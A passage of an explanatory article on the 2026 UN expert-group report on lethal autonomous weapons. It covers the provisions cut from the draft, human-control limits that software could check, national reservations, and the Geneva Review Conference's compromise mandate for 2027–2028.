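The final version is weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch reports that the text no longer mentions design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also now covers only the laws of war instead of all international law. That matters if police use the weapons, because human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, but does not say which state wanted which cut.

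Some of the cuts were made for drafting reasons. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another transcript, records the chair's explanation that some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He also said that some delegations objected to terms with no agreed meaning in humanitarian law, which probably included reliability and explainability. The Pentagon has included reliability and traceability in its AI principles since 2020, so a state could object to the terms in an international text without objecting to testing.

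### Limits for machines and duties for people

Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the measures listed in the draft's provision on human control. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the adopted text still specifies how people exercise control. The table combines the draft's measures with duties that the chair or Türkiye's delegate described as part of the adopted text.

| Provision | Text | What software could check | What people must do |
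|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Draft | Whether the detected object belongs to a permitted class | Choose the classes and make sure that such objects are lawful targets there |
| Area | Draft | Whether the target and the blast lie inside the boundary | Draw the boundary and find out which civilians are inside |
| Duration | Draft | Whether the permitted time has run out | Judge how long the information will stay accurate |
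| Number of attacks | Draft | Whether the weapon has reached its limit | Set the limit, including for a group of weapons |
| Changes that only a person may make | Draft | Whether a change carries a valid authorisation | Decide whether the change is justified |
| Responsible chain of command | Draft | Whether someone has recorded an approval | Assess whether the attack would be lawful |
| Legal review of the weapon | Adopted | Almost nothing | Examine the weapon and its intended use |
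| Understanding its use and likely effects | Adopted | Whether operators have completed training | Understand what the weapon may do in these circumstances |
| Responsibility and accountability | Adopted | Whether the records are complete | Investigate and punish violations |

The prototype already checked the type of target and the mission boundary, and its approved strike zones narrowed the area further. Adding a clock and a counter would be simple:

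`PROHIBIT IF NOT WithinPermittedTime`

`PROHIBIT IF NOT StrikesRemaining`

Like the safer version of the zone rule, these block the strike if the clock or the counter fails.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) describes an earlier consensus text that already called for states to limit the types of targets, the duration and the scope of operations. These limits reduce the number of mistakes a weapon can make, but they don't make any single strike lawful. A drone allowed to attack only one class of vehicle, within a set area and time, could still hit an ambulance that it had misidentified.

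*Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute, the US military academy's institute on the laws of war, points out that an operator who selects the target in advance can complete the duty to verify it before deploying the weapon. National military manuals apply this duty to the particular object or person. The Norwegian manual, for example, requires attackers to find "the right person" in a planned attack. An officer who approves a class of vehicle hasn't verified any vehicle in it, so either the weapon must be able to verify each target or the officer must confine the weapon to a place where nothing else resembles the target.

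Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that human control creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control in every phase. It also recorded that the weapon may perform functions on its own within mission parameters a person has authorised. A country could therefore endorse the whole text and still launch a drone that chooses its own targets.

### The Review Conference

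The parties took up the report at their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Any one of the three could have blocked it under the consensus rule.

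The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and will then recommend its legal form. They could recommend a binding protocol, but the parties would not be obliged to adopt it. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

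Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reported. The compromise goes further than the 2021 mandate, which only asked experts to consider proposals and develop possible measures, but it gives the states that opposed binding rules another chance to block them in 2028.

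Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations, and the Assembly can act by majority vote. Campaigners took a similar route with landmines and cluster munitions, when sympathetic governments negotiated bans outside the consensus process. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined either earlier ban.
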